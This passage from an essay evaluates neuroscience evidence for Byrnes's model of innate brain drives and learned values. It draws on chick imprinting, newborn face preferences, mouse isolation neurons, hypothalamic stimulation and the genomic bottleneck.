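They also kept an untrained preference. Horn and McCabe discovered this in 1984 when they reviewed several experiments. The lesions had severely impaired chicks trained on the red box but only mildly impaired chicks trained on a stuffed jungle fowl. Johnson and Horn then gave chicks reared in the dark a choice between a stuffed hen and objects made from jumbled pieces of a hen's pelt. The chicks preferred objects with the features of the head and neck in the right arrangement. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, reports that later work narrowed this to the arrangement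 of eyes and mouth. The species hardly mattered, and the chicks would even approach a stuffed polecat, a predator.

Chicks whose IMM had been destroyed still showed this preference, but they could not learn to recognise a particular hen. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed fowl, intact chicks preferred it to a similar-looking one, but chicks without an IMM did not.

Losing one ability while keeping another is much better evidence than a deficit alone, because it rules out general damage. But it doesn't quite prove that there are two systems. Suppose a single system needed 60% of its capacity to recognise a red box and only 20% to approach a hen. Damage that left 40% would abolish the box preference and spare the hen preference, but no amount of damage could abolish the hen preference and spare the box preference. To rule out a single system of this kind, researchers also need something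 that changes the hen preference without changing imprinting on the box.

The Cambridge group found something close to this. Chicks with more testosterone had a stronger preference for the stuffed hen, but testosterone was unrelated to preference for the red box. A poison that depletes noradrenaline in the forebrain severely impaired imprinting on the box but did not affect the untrained preference. A lesion that removed only the hen preference would be stronger evidence than a correlation with a hormone, but it may be impossible to make. Johnson and colleagues think the preference probably depends on the optic tectum, the bird's version of the superior colliculus, and much of a bird's vision passes through it.

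So chicks very probably have two systems, but the location of the innate one is less certain. *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress* describes a part of the chick's amygdala that responds to hens but not to scrambled pictures of them. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* links the preference for certain kinds of movement to activity in the lateral septum, which Byrnes counts as part of the Learning Subsystem. These regions may only receive the result of a computation done in the tectum. But the lesions place the innate preference outside the IMM, not necessarily outside the forebrain, so someone who believes in prewired cortex could put it in a neighbouring area.

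### How a red box gains value

A chick can become attached to a rotating red box, an object evolution did not prepare it for. This is a clear example of what the value inference describes, because the chick comes to want something it had to learn about. It is less clear whether the attachment forms in the way Byrnes proposes.

Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, considered several ways in which the innate preference might guide the learning. The simplest is that the preference makes the chick look at hens, and the IMM learns about whatever the chick looks at. Alternatively, the innate detector might send the IMM a signal to learn now. Byrnes's model needs something more like this signal, because a Thought Assessor learns by comparing its forecast with what the Steering Subsystem does.

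The chick experiments rule out the possibility that the innate preference is a filter that admits only hen-like objects, because chicks go on learning about artificial objects after the preference has appeared. They don't show whether the preference directs attention or provides a teaching signal. Chicks give up an attachment to a box more readily than an attachment to a hen, which could mean that they learned more effectively from the hen. But Morton and Johnson point out that this would also happen if the innate preference kept drawing the chick towards the hen during retraining.

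In a 1968 experiment, Bateson and Reese imprinted some chicks on a lit, rotating box, then let those chicks and others that had never seen it press a pedal to bring it into view. The imprinted chicks learned no faster than the others. Morton and Johnson infer that the part of the brain that learns actions can't use the memory formed by imprinting. The experiment also shows that chicks will learn a new action to see a conspicuous object before they have imprinted on it, which is good evidence for an innate reward, at least in birds.

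The same result fits poorly with the value inference. If imprinting makes the brain forecast more reward from the box, imprinted chicks should have been keener to see it and probably quicker to learn. Perhaps both groups were already learning as fast as chicks can. If not, imprinting may make chicks approach an object without giving it the general-purpose value that Byrnes calls valence.

### Rats and babies without a forebrain

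The chicks lost only a small part of the forebrain. In 1978 Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren studied rats with no working forebrain. They cut through the brain just in front of the midbrain, disconnecting the cortex, striatum, amygdala and hypothalamus from the brainstem, and fed the rats through a tube to keep them alive. Then they put small amounts of liquid into the rats' mouths and filmed their reactions.

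An intact rat licks and sticks out its tongue when it tastes sugar. When it tastes bitter quinine, it gapes, shakes its head and rubs its chin on the floor. The rats without a forebrain reacted in much the same way. In a related experiment that year, Grill and Norgren found that such rats still stopped accepting food when they were full, but did not learn to avoid a taste that came before an illness, which intact rats often learn after a single experience. Like the chicks, these rats kept the innate response without the learned one.

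Jacob Steiner reported something similar in humans in 1973. He gave sweet, sour and bitter solutions to healthy newborns and to a few born with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the forebrain never forms. Both groups relaxed and sucked when they tasted the sweet solution, and grimaced or gaped when they tasted the bitter one.

These results strongly support one premise of Byrnes's argument, that the brainstem can tell good tastes from bad ones without learned concepts. They are weaker evidence about reward, because a grimace might be a reflex that causes no learning in the rest of the brain, and a rat without a forebrain can't show whether it would work for sugar. The results also don't count against either of the main rivals to his view, since both allow for innate taste reactions in the brainstem.

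Bjorn Merker's 2007 review of life without a cortex covers a wider range of behaviour. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still grow up to play, groom, mate and look after their young, though often less skilfully. Merker also describes children with hydranencephaly, in which fluid replaces most of the cortex before birth. Many of them smile and laugh, or cry and arch their backs, at appropriate moments. Their families report that the children prefer familiar people and particular pieces of music.

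Merker writes about consciousness, but his examples also matter for the reward inference. They suggest that an animal can have drives for play and company without a cortex. The preference for familiar people is harder to interpret, because the children must have learned it using some part of the brain. Byrnes could attribute it to surviving parts of the striatum or amygdala, which he also counts among the learning regions. If a child with only a brainstem and hypothalamus had such preferences, Byrnes would have to change which regions he assigns to each of his two subsystems.

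Damage rarely removes the whole cortex and nothing else. Children with hydranencephaly often keep some islands of cortex, and it is hard to tell whether these islands function. Brains that lose tissue early can also reorganise, so a brainstem that has never had a cortex above it may take on functions it wouldn't have in a healthy child. And losing an ability doesn't prove that the damaged region was responsible for it, since the damage may have deprived another region of its input.

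Reorganisation in the chick brain can easily mislead researchers. According to *Mapping the Neural Substrates of Recent and Remote Visual Imprinting Memory*, a second memory store begins to work four to six hours after training, and by 26 hours it can support the preference without the IMM. Researchers who waited until the next day to operate might have found the preference unharmed and concluded that the IMM played no part in it. McCabe reports that the second store forms if the right IMM is intact after training, but not if only the left one is.

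Taste signals in rats also make an extra stop in the brainstem on their way to the forebrain, which the main pathway in primates skips. A rat's brainstem might therefore do more with taste than a human's. This makes Steiner's observations of babies with anencephaly valuable, even though he saw few of them and the condition often damages the brainstem as well.

### What controls a newborn's movements

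Healthy newborns have a cortex, but it may not yet control their behavior. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over a newborn's eyes, face, head or limbs, and gains it gradually over the first year and beyond. Some of their best evidence comes from infant rats. A rat's motor cortex is active long before it can produce movement, and at that stage it mostly responds to movements the brainstem has already produced, including twitches during sleep. Blumberg and Adolph think psychologists often attribute behavior to a baby's cortex when the brainstem produced it.

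If they are right, Byrnes has an answer to many claims of innate knowledge. But the cortex might contain knowledge before it controls any muscles. Defenders of evolutionary pretraining could compare such a cortex to a trained network not yet connected to a robot's motors.

A cortex that contained a lot of knowledge but had no effect on behavior might technically fit Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch, because its outputs would be useless. But the genome could still attach values to the concepts in it, even if the baby couldn't act on them. Blumberg and Adolph therefore remove some of the evidence for a prewired cortex but provide little evidence against it.

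### Faces in the first hour

Babies begin to follow face-like patterns within minutes of birth. Byrnes's model requires a detector outside the cortex to explain this. The detector also matters for conclusion C, the hope of copying human social drives into a machine, because an innate drive towards people requires a way to detect them before the baby learns what a person is.

In 1975 Goren, Sarty and Wu reported that babies with a median age of nine minutes followed a drawing of a face further than a scrambled version. Psychologists largely ignored the finding, partly because month-old babies showed no such preference in standard tests. Johnson, Morton and two colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 babies about 37 minutes old. An experimenter slowly moved head-shaped boards around each baby along an arc marked in degrees. Each board showed a face, a scrambled face or nothing, and she couldn't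 see which because the backs were identical.

On average, the babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank board for 21. The babies therefore preferred the face to the scrambled face, but by much less than they preferred either one to the blank board.

A second experiment, with 41 babies, tested how much facial detail they needed. The babies followed the face further than an upside-down pattern, but not reliably further than three dark squares in the positions of the eyes and mouth (*p* = 0.064). In a later experiment, day-old babies even followed the squares slightly further than the face, though this difference could easily have been due to chance. The mechanism that detects faces at birth may therefore need only three blobs in the right places.

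Morton and Johnson think it unlikely that the babies learned about faces in the delivery room. Some of the staff in the 1975 study wore partial masks, and if babies were learning, older ones should have shown a stronger preference. In the 41 babies, the correlation between age and preference was slightly negative (*r* = −0.20), and among 20 babies on their second day it was clearly negative (*r* = −0.50). But newborns do learn fast. In a 1989 study by Bushnell and colleagues, babies who were on average less than two days old saw their mother beside a stranger and looked at her about 60% of the time, with smell controlled for. They may have recognised only her hairline, but even a two-day-old is a poor example of a baby with no experience.

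Morton and Johnson proposed two mechanisms to explain the missing preference at one month. CONSPEC is innate and turns the baby towards faces, while CONLERN gradually learns what faces look like. They tested this explanation with two tasks. In one, they showed a picture straight ahead and timed how long the baby looked at it. In the other, they slowly rotated the baby's chair, so the baby had to keep turning back to see the picture.

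| Average age | Looked longer at a face straight ahead | Kept turning further towards a face |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | No | Yes |
| 10 weeks | Yes | No |

Researchers would want to see this reversal in the chicks. Five-week-olds have one ability but not the other, and ten-week-olds have the reverse. A single mechanism that only strengthened or faded with age could not easily produce both patterns.

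The claim that CONSPEC lies outside the cortex is less secure. Morton and Johnson proposed the superior colliculus mainly because its connections from the eye mature earlier than those of the visual cortex, not because of recordings or lesions in babies. They acknowledge that day-old babies can detect the orientation of a bar, an ability that scientists usually attribute to the cortex, so some of the cortex may be working at birth.

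Another explanation of newborns' preference for faces doesn't require a face detector. Newborns have blurry vision and see large, high-contrast shapes best, so the eyes and mouth may just be easy to see. Kleiner tested this in 1987. Any picture can be broken down into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Kleiner combined the amplitudes of a face with the phases of a lattice to make a pattern with a face's contrast but not its layout. In 48 newborns, amplitude explained most preferences. But when babies had to choose between this pattern and the original face drawing, they looked at the drawing 69% of the time.

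Morton and Johnson take the last result as evidence that newborns know something about the layout of a face, though Kleiner drew a different conclusion from her data. They also found that a checkerboard designed for newborn eyesight attracted babies far more than their drawing of a face. More recently, a robot with a simple model of how newborns combine the images from their two eyes reproduced some of the face-tracking results. Neither a face detector nor blurry vision would require innate knowledge in the cortex. But if blurry vision fully explains the preference, it isn't a specific signal for people, and human social drives would need other cues, such as voices, smell or touch.

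### The superior colliculus in adult monkeys

In 2024, Yu, Katz and colleagues at the US National Eye Institute tested part of this proposal directly in *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*. They recorded from neurons in the superior colliculus while monkeys viewed pictures of faces and other objects. The neurons responded differently to faces within 50 milliseconds, well before the face areas of the cortex respond, and their activity distinguished faces from other objects about 80% of the time.

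Byrnes would predict this. But when Yu and colleagues temporarily inactivated the lateral geniculate nucleus, the main relay from the eye to the cortex, almost all visual responses in the colliculus disappeared, including the responses to faces. The colliculus has its own connections from the eye, so a detector that worked independently of the cortex should have kept working.

This is a serious problem for a simple version of Byrnes's model. In his account the Steering Subsystem has its own senses, but in these monkeys the colliculus gets most of its usable visual information through the cortex. Byrnes's favourite example, a mouse running from an expanding dark shape, may not apply to primates. Most of the nerve cells that connect a mouse's eye to its brain send signals to the colliculus. In primates, the colliculus receives only about 10% of the connections from the eye, according to *Visual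 activity in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex* (Katz, Yu and Krauzlis, 2024).

Still, the experiment doesn't show that the cortex detects the faces. Inactivating the relay abolished nearly every visual response, and such a general deficit would have been unconvincing evidence in the chicks. The early visual cortex might pass on information about edges and contrast, which the colliculus then uses to detect faces. The speed of the response fits this explanation, since the signal reaches the colliculus before the cortical face areas show a preference for faces.

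The monkeys were also adults. A newborn's colliculus might rely on its direct input from the eye and come to depend on the cortex later, much as Morton and Johnson suppose that the cortex takes over during the first months. A baby also may not need a detector as accurate as the adult's. A weak, blurry pathway might be enough to detect three blobs, even if it can't support the responses Yu and colleagues measured. Richard Krauzlis, a senior member of the team, suggested in an NIH press release that the circuit may help drive the development of more advanced face recognition. Morton and Johnson gave CONSPEC a similar role, but Krauzlis's circuit runs through the cortex.

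These replies are reasonable, but they are still guesses about newborns. Researchers could test them in newborn monkeys that have never seen a face. They would record from the colliculus while showing the monkeys three blobs arranged like a face and the same blobs upside down. They would then inactivate the visual cortex, or the relay that supplies it, and check whether the colliculus still distinguishes the two patterns and whether the monkeys still turn towards the face-like one.

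If both responses remained, Byrnes would have the detector he needs, and the adult result would only show that the circuit changes with age. If the colliculus still responded to light and movement but no longer distinguished the patterns, the cortex would probably be responsible for the face preference at birth, which would be strong evidence against the claim that the newborn cortex is useless. If the colliculus stopped responding to anything, as in the adults, researchers would have to inactivate smaller parts of the cortex to find out what the cortex contributes. But a colliculus that needed cortical input from the first day would already be hard to reconcile with the idea that the Steering Subsystem has its own senses.

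## Hypothalamic neurons that track the need for company

A circuit that turns newborns towards faces would explain why babies look at people, but not why anyone wants company. To explain that, Byrnes needs innate drives that make contact with others rewarding or its absence unpleasant. He claims that such drives exist, that the rest of the brain uses them to learn what to value, and that human fairness, guilt and compassion descend from them. Each claim could be true without the next. A mouse could have an innate urge to huddle and learn nothing from it, and even if mice learned a great deal from that urge, it might have nothing to do with human guilt. Researchers have good evidence that mice have a social drive, some evidence that mice learn from it, and very little evidence that human morals come from drives like it.

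### Isolation and reunion

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, looked for a social drive in adult female mice. They avoided males, which may fight or try to mate after isolation. Sisters lived together in groups of at least three. The researchers moved one sister to a cage of her own and, after one, three and five days, gave her ten minutes with a former cagemate. They timed how long she spent approaching, sniffing, grooming or crawling under the other mouse.

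The longer a mouse had been alone, the more contact she sought, up to about five days. An hour together satisfied the need built up over those five days. Hunger follows the same pattern. In The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice*, Catherine Dulac, who led the study, compares such needs to a counter that tracks how much food, sleep or water an animal has to make up. All six strains the team tried behaved this way, though to different degrees. The FVB strain reacted strongly, and C57, a common laboratory strain, moderately. Isolated mice showed no extra interest in objects and no more anxiety than other mice, so they seemed to want company in particular.

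To find the neurons responsible, the team implanted a lens in the medial preoptic nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus important for social behaviour, and recorded from six mice of each of these two strains. Some neurons fired while a mouse was alone, stopped firing when her cagemate arrived, and started again when the cagemate left. Liu and colleagues call these isolation neurons, and call those with the reverse pattern reunion neurons.

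The researchers identified these neurons by their response to reunion, so finding them is weak evidence on its own. But the isolation neurons were more active in mice that sought more contact, and in FVB mice than in C57 mice. Most of them also seem to belong to one cell type, which uses the gene *Mc4r*. When the researchers recorded only from cells that use this gene, in three mice, 67% of the responsive cells behaved like isolation neurons, three times the share among neurons in general.

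The team then used light to switch the neurons on or off:

| What the researchers did | Mice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Activated isolation neurons in group-housed mice during a meeting | 10 | More social contact |
| Activated isolation neurons only before a meeting | 7–11 | More contact afterwards, rising with the length of stimulation |
| Activated isolation neurons whenever a mouse entered one chamber | 8 | Mice avoided the chamber |
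| Silenced isolation neurons before reunion | 8 | Less contact than isolated mice usually seek |
| Activated reunion neurons after isolation | 6 | Less contact than isolated mice usually seek |
| Activated reunion neurons whenever a mouse entered one chamber | 7 | Mice preferred the chamber |
| Silenced reunion neurons during reunion | 8 | No increase in contact |

The last result does not fit the theory, because silencing neurons that signal "enough company" should have made the mice seek more of it. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method missed some reunion neurons, or that mice have other ways to sense when they have had enough company. Either may be true, but for now the evidence for the isolation neurons is stronger than the evidence for the reunion neurons.

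These results also bear on an old objection to experiments of this kind. Jules Masserman stimulated the hypothalamus in cats and found that their emotional displays stopped as soon as the current did, and that a cat drinking milk kept drinking during them. According to the history *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, he concluded that the displays were mechanical responses with no more emotional value than a muscle contraction. The isolation neurons don't fit that description. After 5 to 20 minutes of stimulation while she was alone, a mouse sought more contact in a meeting that began after the stimulating light was off, so the stimulation had left something like a need.

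Disliking solitude and seeking company depended on different outputs of the isolation neurons. Stimulating only the fibres that run to the lateral habenula, a region that processes unpleasant events, made six mice avoid the place where it happened but did not make them seek extra contact. Stimulating the fibres to another part of the hypothalamus made mice eat less, but they neither avoided the place nor sought extra contact. Seeking company seems to depend partly on the hormone oxytocin, since mice given a drug that blocks its receptors during isolation sought less contact afterwards. Mice may still seek company because solitude feels bad. Company could not stop the stimulation in the habenula experiment, so those mice had no reason to seek it.

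### A need that a cloth tunnel can satisfy

An innate drive needs a trigger that the genome can specify, and for the need for company that trigger seems to be mainly touch. Mice kept behind a perforated divider for three days could hear and smell their sisters, but afterward they sought as much contact as mice that had lived alone. Blind and sighted FVB mice behaved alike, and losing the ability to sense certain pheromones made no difference. But a drug that dulls touch made isolated mice take longer to satisfy their need for company, and mice engineered to lack certain touch neurons sought less contact after isolation.

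In the 1950s Harry Harlow found that baby monkeys preferred a soft cloth "mother" to a wire one, and Liu and colleagues designed a similar test for mice. After a day alone, FVB mice ran through a cloth-lined tunnel more often than a bare one. Thirty trips through the cloth-lined tunnel, but not the bare one, reduced how much contact they sought with a cagemate. Soft touch inhibited more than 90% of the 15 isolation neurons recorded in this test and excited about 35% of the 27 reunion neurons.

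These are probably the study's most useful results for Byrnes. Touch gives the hypothalamus something close to a dedicated signal for company, so a circuit can respond to other mice without a concept of a mouse. But cloth can substitute for another mouse, much as a chick can imprint on a rotating red box instead of a hen. Cloth might also satisfy a machine built with a copy of this drive.

However, touch can't be the only cue. C57 mice showed no preference for the cloth tunnel, even after longer isolation. And in four FVB mice, the neurons responded differently to an unfamiliar female of another strain than to a cagemate, though both are soft. Perhaps this is because strangers touch each other less. But the circuit may also use learned information about who the other mouse is, since the isolation neurons receive input from 12 areas, including parts of the cortex and hippocampus.

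All the mice in the main experiments grew up with company, so they could have learned to need it. Learning seems unlikely to explain the circuit as a whole, which uses recognisable cell types in the same place in both strains and responds to a simple kind of touch. Genes affect the strength of the need, because the offspring of FVB and C57 parents sought more contact than C57 mice did. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still play with and groom other rats. Together, these findings make a good case for an innate social drive in rodents, but a stronger test would use mice that had never had a companion.

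### Whether loneliness teaches

A drive produces learning if it changes what an animal values later, when the drive's signal is absent. The chamber test in the table can't show this, because the light came on whenever the mouse was in the chamber, so she may just have moved away from something unpleasant.

Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016), in *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, ran a better test on different cells, the dopamine neurons of the dorsal raphe nucleus in the brainstem. A day of isolation strengthened the excitatory connections onto these neurons, but moving to a new cage with companions did not. In recordings from nine mice, the neurons also responded more strongly to a first meeting with a young mouse if the recorded mouse had been alone beforehand. Their role must differ from that of the isolation neurons, which stop firing at such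 meetings.

When the researchers activated these dopamine neurons in 11 group-housed mice, the mice spent more time near a young mouse in a wire cup. Silencing the neurons reduced interest in company, but only after isolation. Activation seemed to be unpleasant when no other mouse was present. Six mice that had been stimulated in one part of a box later avoided that part, compared with six controls, when returned to the box without stimulation (*p* = 0.038).

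So the mice had attached a bad value to a place they had learned, as the value inference predicts. But the experiment was small, and it doesn't show that loneliness teaches mice to value one another, since mice also learn to avoid places where they have had an electric shock.

Liu and colleagues found a possible route for that kind of teaching. The reunion neurons send many fibres to the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the dopamine neurons involved in reward, and dopamine rose in part of the striatum when mice met again. Dopamine in the striatum often drives learning, but the team measured only how much contact the mice sought, not what they learned from the rise in dopamine.

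Experience may also change how the drive works. Matthews and colleagues found that stimulation increased interest in company more in dominant mice than in subordinate ones, and rank accounted for about half of the variation among 11 mice. They suggest that dominant mice enjoy company more and so miss it more. But they don't know whether rank changes the neurons or differences in the neurons help determine rank.

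### Shame from an electrode

Unlike mice, people can report what they feel when the hypothalamus is stimulated. *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus* (Parvizi, Veit and colleagues, 2022) describes one patient who had electrodes in 170 brain regions. Stimulating a site near the ventromedial hypothalamus, where stimulation makes animals attack, made the patient feel profound shame, sadness and fear, but no anger. The effect depended on the dose, and the team checked it against sham stimulation, so suggestion probably doesn't explain it.

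Chen and Macosko cite this case in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, along with reports of despair and extreme generosity from stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus. They also state that compassion and social bonding are innate drives in the steering regions, but one patient can't support so broad a claim. The hypothalamus may have an innate signal for shame, or it may produce a vaguer bad feeling that the cortex interprets as shame using what the patient has learned. Byrnes could accept either explanation. But the current also evoked responses in the amygdala, the hippocampus and several areas of the cortex, so it may have activated learned associations there directly.

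Stimulation near the hypothalamus more often has simple physical effects. Neudorfer and colleagues catalogued 627 immediate responses in 58 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, and the most common were a racing heart (31%) and a feeling of warmth (25%). Their target was a nearby bundle of fibres, so these results don't contradict the report of shame, though they do show how unusual it is.

Producing a feeling by stimulating a brain area also doesn't show that the feeling originates there. In *Integrative roles of human amygdala subdivisions*, stimulating the amygdala produced emotions 25 times in eight patients, including grief, disdain and tenderness. Byrnes assigns much of the amygdala to the Learning Subsystem, so he can't treat every such result as evidence of an innate source. Outward behaviour is even weaker evidence, because it can occur without the matching feeling. *Affect before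 diagnosis* describes patients who cried without feeling sad when doctors stimulated the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure near the hypothalamus, and others who laughed and felt real mirth.

### Morals learned from other people

The rival view that motives come from culture is compatible with every mouse result so far. A drive for company might keep children close to other people, who then teach them to care about fair shares and to feel guilty about broken promises.

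The best evidence for this view comes from comparing societies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported in 2001 that average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from about a quarter of the sum to more than half. In 2015, Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues offered pairs of children in seven societies unequal shares of sweets. Children in all seven came to refuse deals that gave them less than their partner, but older children in only three also refused deals that gave them more.

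Refusing an unfair advantage is closer to what most people mean by fairness, and it seems to need a particular kind of upbringing. Byrnes could reply that resentment of a smaller share is innate, while the rest of our sense of fairness comes from an innate wish for approval, which attaches to whatever local adults praise. Asterisk explains shame in a similar way. A Thought Assessor can learn which situations with important scientists lead to an innate unpleasant reaction, even though nothing in the hypothalamus represents "important scientist". This explanation is coherent, but nobody has identified the circuits it requires in humans.

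The two views make more clearly different predictions about guilt when nobody is watching. If guilt is a learned forecast of disapproval, it should weaken whenever no disapproval follows, just as the paper hat lost its value when no sugar came with it. If each unnoticed theft reduced the forecast by a tenth, it would have about 12% of its original strength after twenty thefts (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If people copy motives directly, guilt should depend on how others behave, whether or not the thief gets caught. In real thieves, imagining getting caught may trigger the innate reaction again, which would complicate the comparison. But an experiment could vary the consequences of theft independently of the examples people see, which a comparison of societies can't do.

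### Why twins can't settle it

Twin studies seem to offer a shortcut. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. A simple estimate of heritability doubles the difference between the correlations of the two kinds of twin:

*h*² = 2 (*r*identical − *r*fraternal)

If scores for valuing loyalty correlated at 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins, heritability would be 0.4, meaning that genetic differences would account for 40% of the variation in scores in that population.

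Genes could produce this result in several ways. They might make company more rewarding to some people, or make some people learn faster from rejection, which would be a difference in learning rules rather than in reward. They might also make some people good at football, so that they spend years in teams that prize loyalty. Someone who favors cultural learning would expect this last route, but it raises *h*² just as the others do. Heritability also measures only differences between people, so a drive that everyone had in equal strength would contribute nothing to it.

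The mouse strains show how much more work it takes to explain a heritable difference. Although FVB and C57 mice differ genetically and researchers control how they grow up, Liu and colleagues can't yet tell whether C57 mice seek less company because they care less about touch, or whether touch matters less to their need for company.

### The argument from psychopathy

Byrnes describes people with psychopathic traits who understand ethics but aren't moved by it. They usually grew up in the same culture as everyone else, so if exposure to other people's morals were enough to produce moral motives, they should have those motives too. He also mentions a class that tried to teach psychopaths empathy and apparently only made them better at faking it.

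This is a reasonable objection to the simplest cultural view, on which children pick up motives as easily as words, but it doesn't show what these people lack. Byrnes suspects that some usual social drives are very weak in them. But laboratory studies have found that psychopathic offenders learn poorly from punishment, which could leave someone with normal drives and few scruples. Others may have learned in a harsh childhood that kindness brings no benefit.

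The evidence is also poor. The story about the class comes from a popular book. Byrnes selected the acquaintances he cites for being *high-functioning*, so they can't show how often a lack of concern goes with high ability. The standard checklist for psychopathy also includes lack of remorse and callousness, so psychopaths lack remorse partly by definition.

Another of his examples is a woman known as SM, who has no working amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions but still has general intelligence. Her case suggests that intelligence doesn't require those emotions, but not that they come from the hypothalamus. A few such cases can show that a capable mind may lack ordinary moral motives, which matters for conclusion A, but they don't show where those motives come from in everyone else.

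### Changing the drive early in life

A more direct test would be to alter the social drive in young animals and see what they want as adults. Isolating pups is too crude, because it also deprives them of everything they would learn from other mice. Isolation also has inconsistent effects. *Oxytocin neurons mediate the effect of social isolation via the VTA circuits* notes that young rodents can become more or less sociable as adults, depending on how long they were isolated.

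Researchers could instead leave pups with their mother and siblings but silence their isolation neurons until adulthood. A second group would have the same neurons silenced for equally long as adults, and a third would undergo the same procedure without the neurons being silenced. They would then let the neurons recover, isolate all the mice and measure how hard each would work to reach a cagemate. If mice normally learn to value company through this drive, those whose neurons were silenced early should be slow to seek it at first and improve with each reunion. If growing up among other mice is enough for them to value company, they should behave normally from the start.

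Normal behaviour would be ambiguous, though, because the isolation neurons might trigger approach directly, without any learning. To test for learning, researchers could let lonely young mice smell almond while light silenced their isolation neurons, and give other mice the same smell and the same light at unrelated times. Weeks later, with no light, all the mice would choose between almond and another smell. If mice learn from being relieved of loneliness, the first group should prefer almond, especially after time alone. They could not have copied this preference, because no other mouse would have shown it to them.

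Researchers could also test the rival view by raising pups with silenced isolation neurons among adults that seek out almond. If the pups came to prefer almond too, they would have acquired a social preference without this drive, though hunger or another drive might still be responsible.

Liu and colleagues recorded only from adults, so researchers would first have to check whether the isolation neurons work in pups. Pups with these neurons silenced might also call less and get less care from their mother, which would change their upbringing as well as their drive for company. Researchers would therefore have to film the nests and compare pups that received similar care.

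Even a clear result would be about the need for company in mice rather than guilt in humans, and nobody can ethically run such an experiment on children. A long study of adopted children could measure how strongly they respond as babies to touch, voices and other people's distress, before they understand any rules. It could then test whether those responses predict later guilt and fairness better than the adoptive family's values do. But a baby who responds warmly to people may also get a warmer upbringing, so culture could still explain part of even a strong association.

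## How much order the cortex has before experience

A lonely mouse can learn to value other mice only if her brain has some way of representing them. If her cortex had an innate concept of another mouse, the genome-access argument would not apply to that concept. The size of the genome is a useful starting point for judging how likely this is.

### What 750 megabytes can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome can hold at most

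3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 750 megabytes

or roughly one compact disc, as *Lost in translation* points out. Recording a single bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion or so synapses would fill almost 17,000 genomes, and a useful list would also have to state which neurons each synapse connects. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put the wiring of the cortex alone at about 260 terabytes, or nearly 350,000 genomes.

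Small brains don't have this problem. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons with about 91,000 possible connections between them, and its genome could hold the full list about 2,000 times. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who worked on the 2024 paper, calls the mismatch in larger brains the *genomic bottleneck*.

The genome is too small to list every synapse, but it can encode rules for wiring them. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes up very little space and specifies a grid of any size. The genome's size therefore doesn't show how much knowledge a compact rule can carry.

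Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with artificial networks. They gave every neuron in an image-recognition network a label of ten binary digits, a crude stand-in for the molecules on a real neuron's surface. A second, much smaller network served as the genome. It took the labels of any two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated this cycle hundreds of times. They describe the goal as minimising

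*J* = *E*₀ + *γH*

where *E*₀ is the error of the rebuilt network before it has any training of its own, *H* is the size of the genome, and *γ* sets the cost of a larger one. In practice they chose a size and then reduced the error as far as they could.

| Task | Adjustable numbers in the large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct for a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
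| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. When the researchers shuffled the rebuilt connections in the digit network, it did no better than guessing, so the rule had captured which neurons to connect as well as the typical strength of a connection.

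The genome in the first row consists of 1,973 numbers, which at 32 bits each would take up about a thousandth of one per cent of the human genome. Someone who believes in evolutionary pretraining can reasonably conclude that the human genome has room for innate detectors of faces, snakes and much else. Lack of space is therefore a poor argument against a short list of built-in concepts.

But these networks don't show that evolution produced such rules. The artificial genome learned from trained connections, as if everything a parent learned were written into its DNA, and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that biology doesn't work this way. Their method also needs a different label for every neuron. Ten billion cortical neurons would need labels of 34 binary digits. Yao and colleagues found 517 clusters of excitatory neurons in the mouse cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas, but a neuron's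 cluster would supply only about nine of those digits. Its position could supply more, but two neighbours of the same type may not differ in any way that a growing nerve fibre could detect.

These labels also matter for the genome-access argument. In the digit network, the output neuron for "7" has the same label in every copy, so a designer could easily connect a reward to it. If cortical neurons lack individual labels, it would be hard for the genome to build a specific concept or to attach a value to it.

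The built-in knowledge helped with new tasks only when it was general. A network that started out able to read digits learned to classify clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. In a transfer from photographs to house numbers, starting with the compressed network's first two layers sped up learning, but starting with its last two slowed it down. The first layers of such networks usually detect simple features such as edges, while the last ones are closer to the categories of the original task. This suggests that animals would benefit more from innate general visual features than from innate knowledge of particular objects, at least if their surroundings vary.

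However, animals need some abilities before they have time to learn them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head out to sea. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that evolution should favour as much innate ability as possible, because young animals often die before they can learn. They admit that their simple model doesn't explain why mammals stay helpless for so long.

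### Categories at two months

Visual cortex is the best place to look for built-in concepts, because researchers know a lot about what it does in adults. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* defines a visual category as a set of things with common features in a typical arrangement. Corridors, for example, have floors, walls and ceilings. Part of the adult visual cortex responds in similar patterns to different members of the same category.

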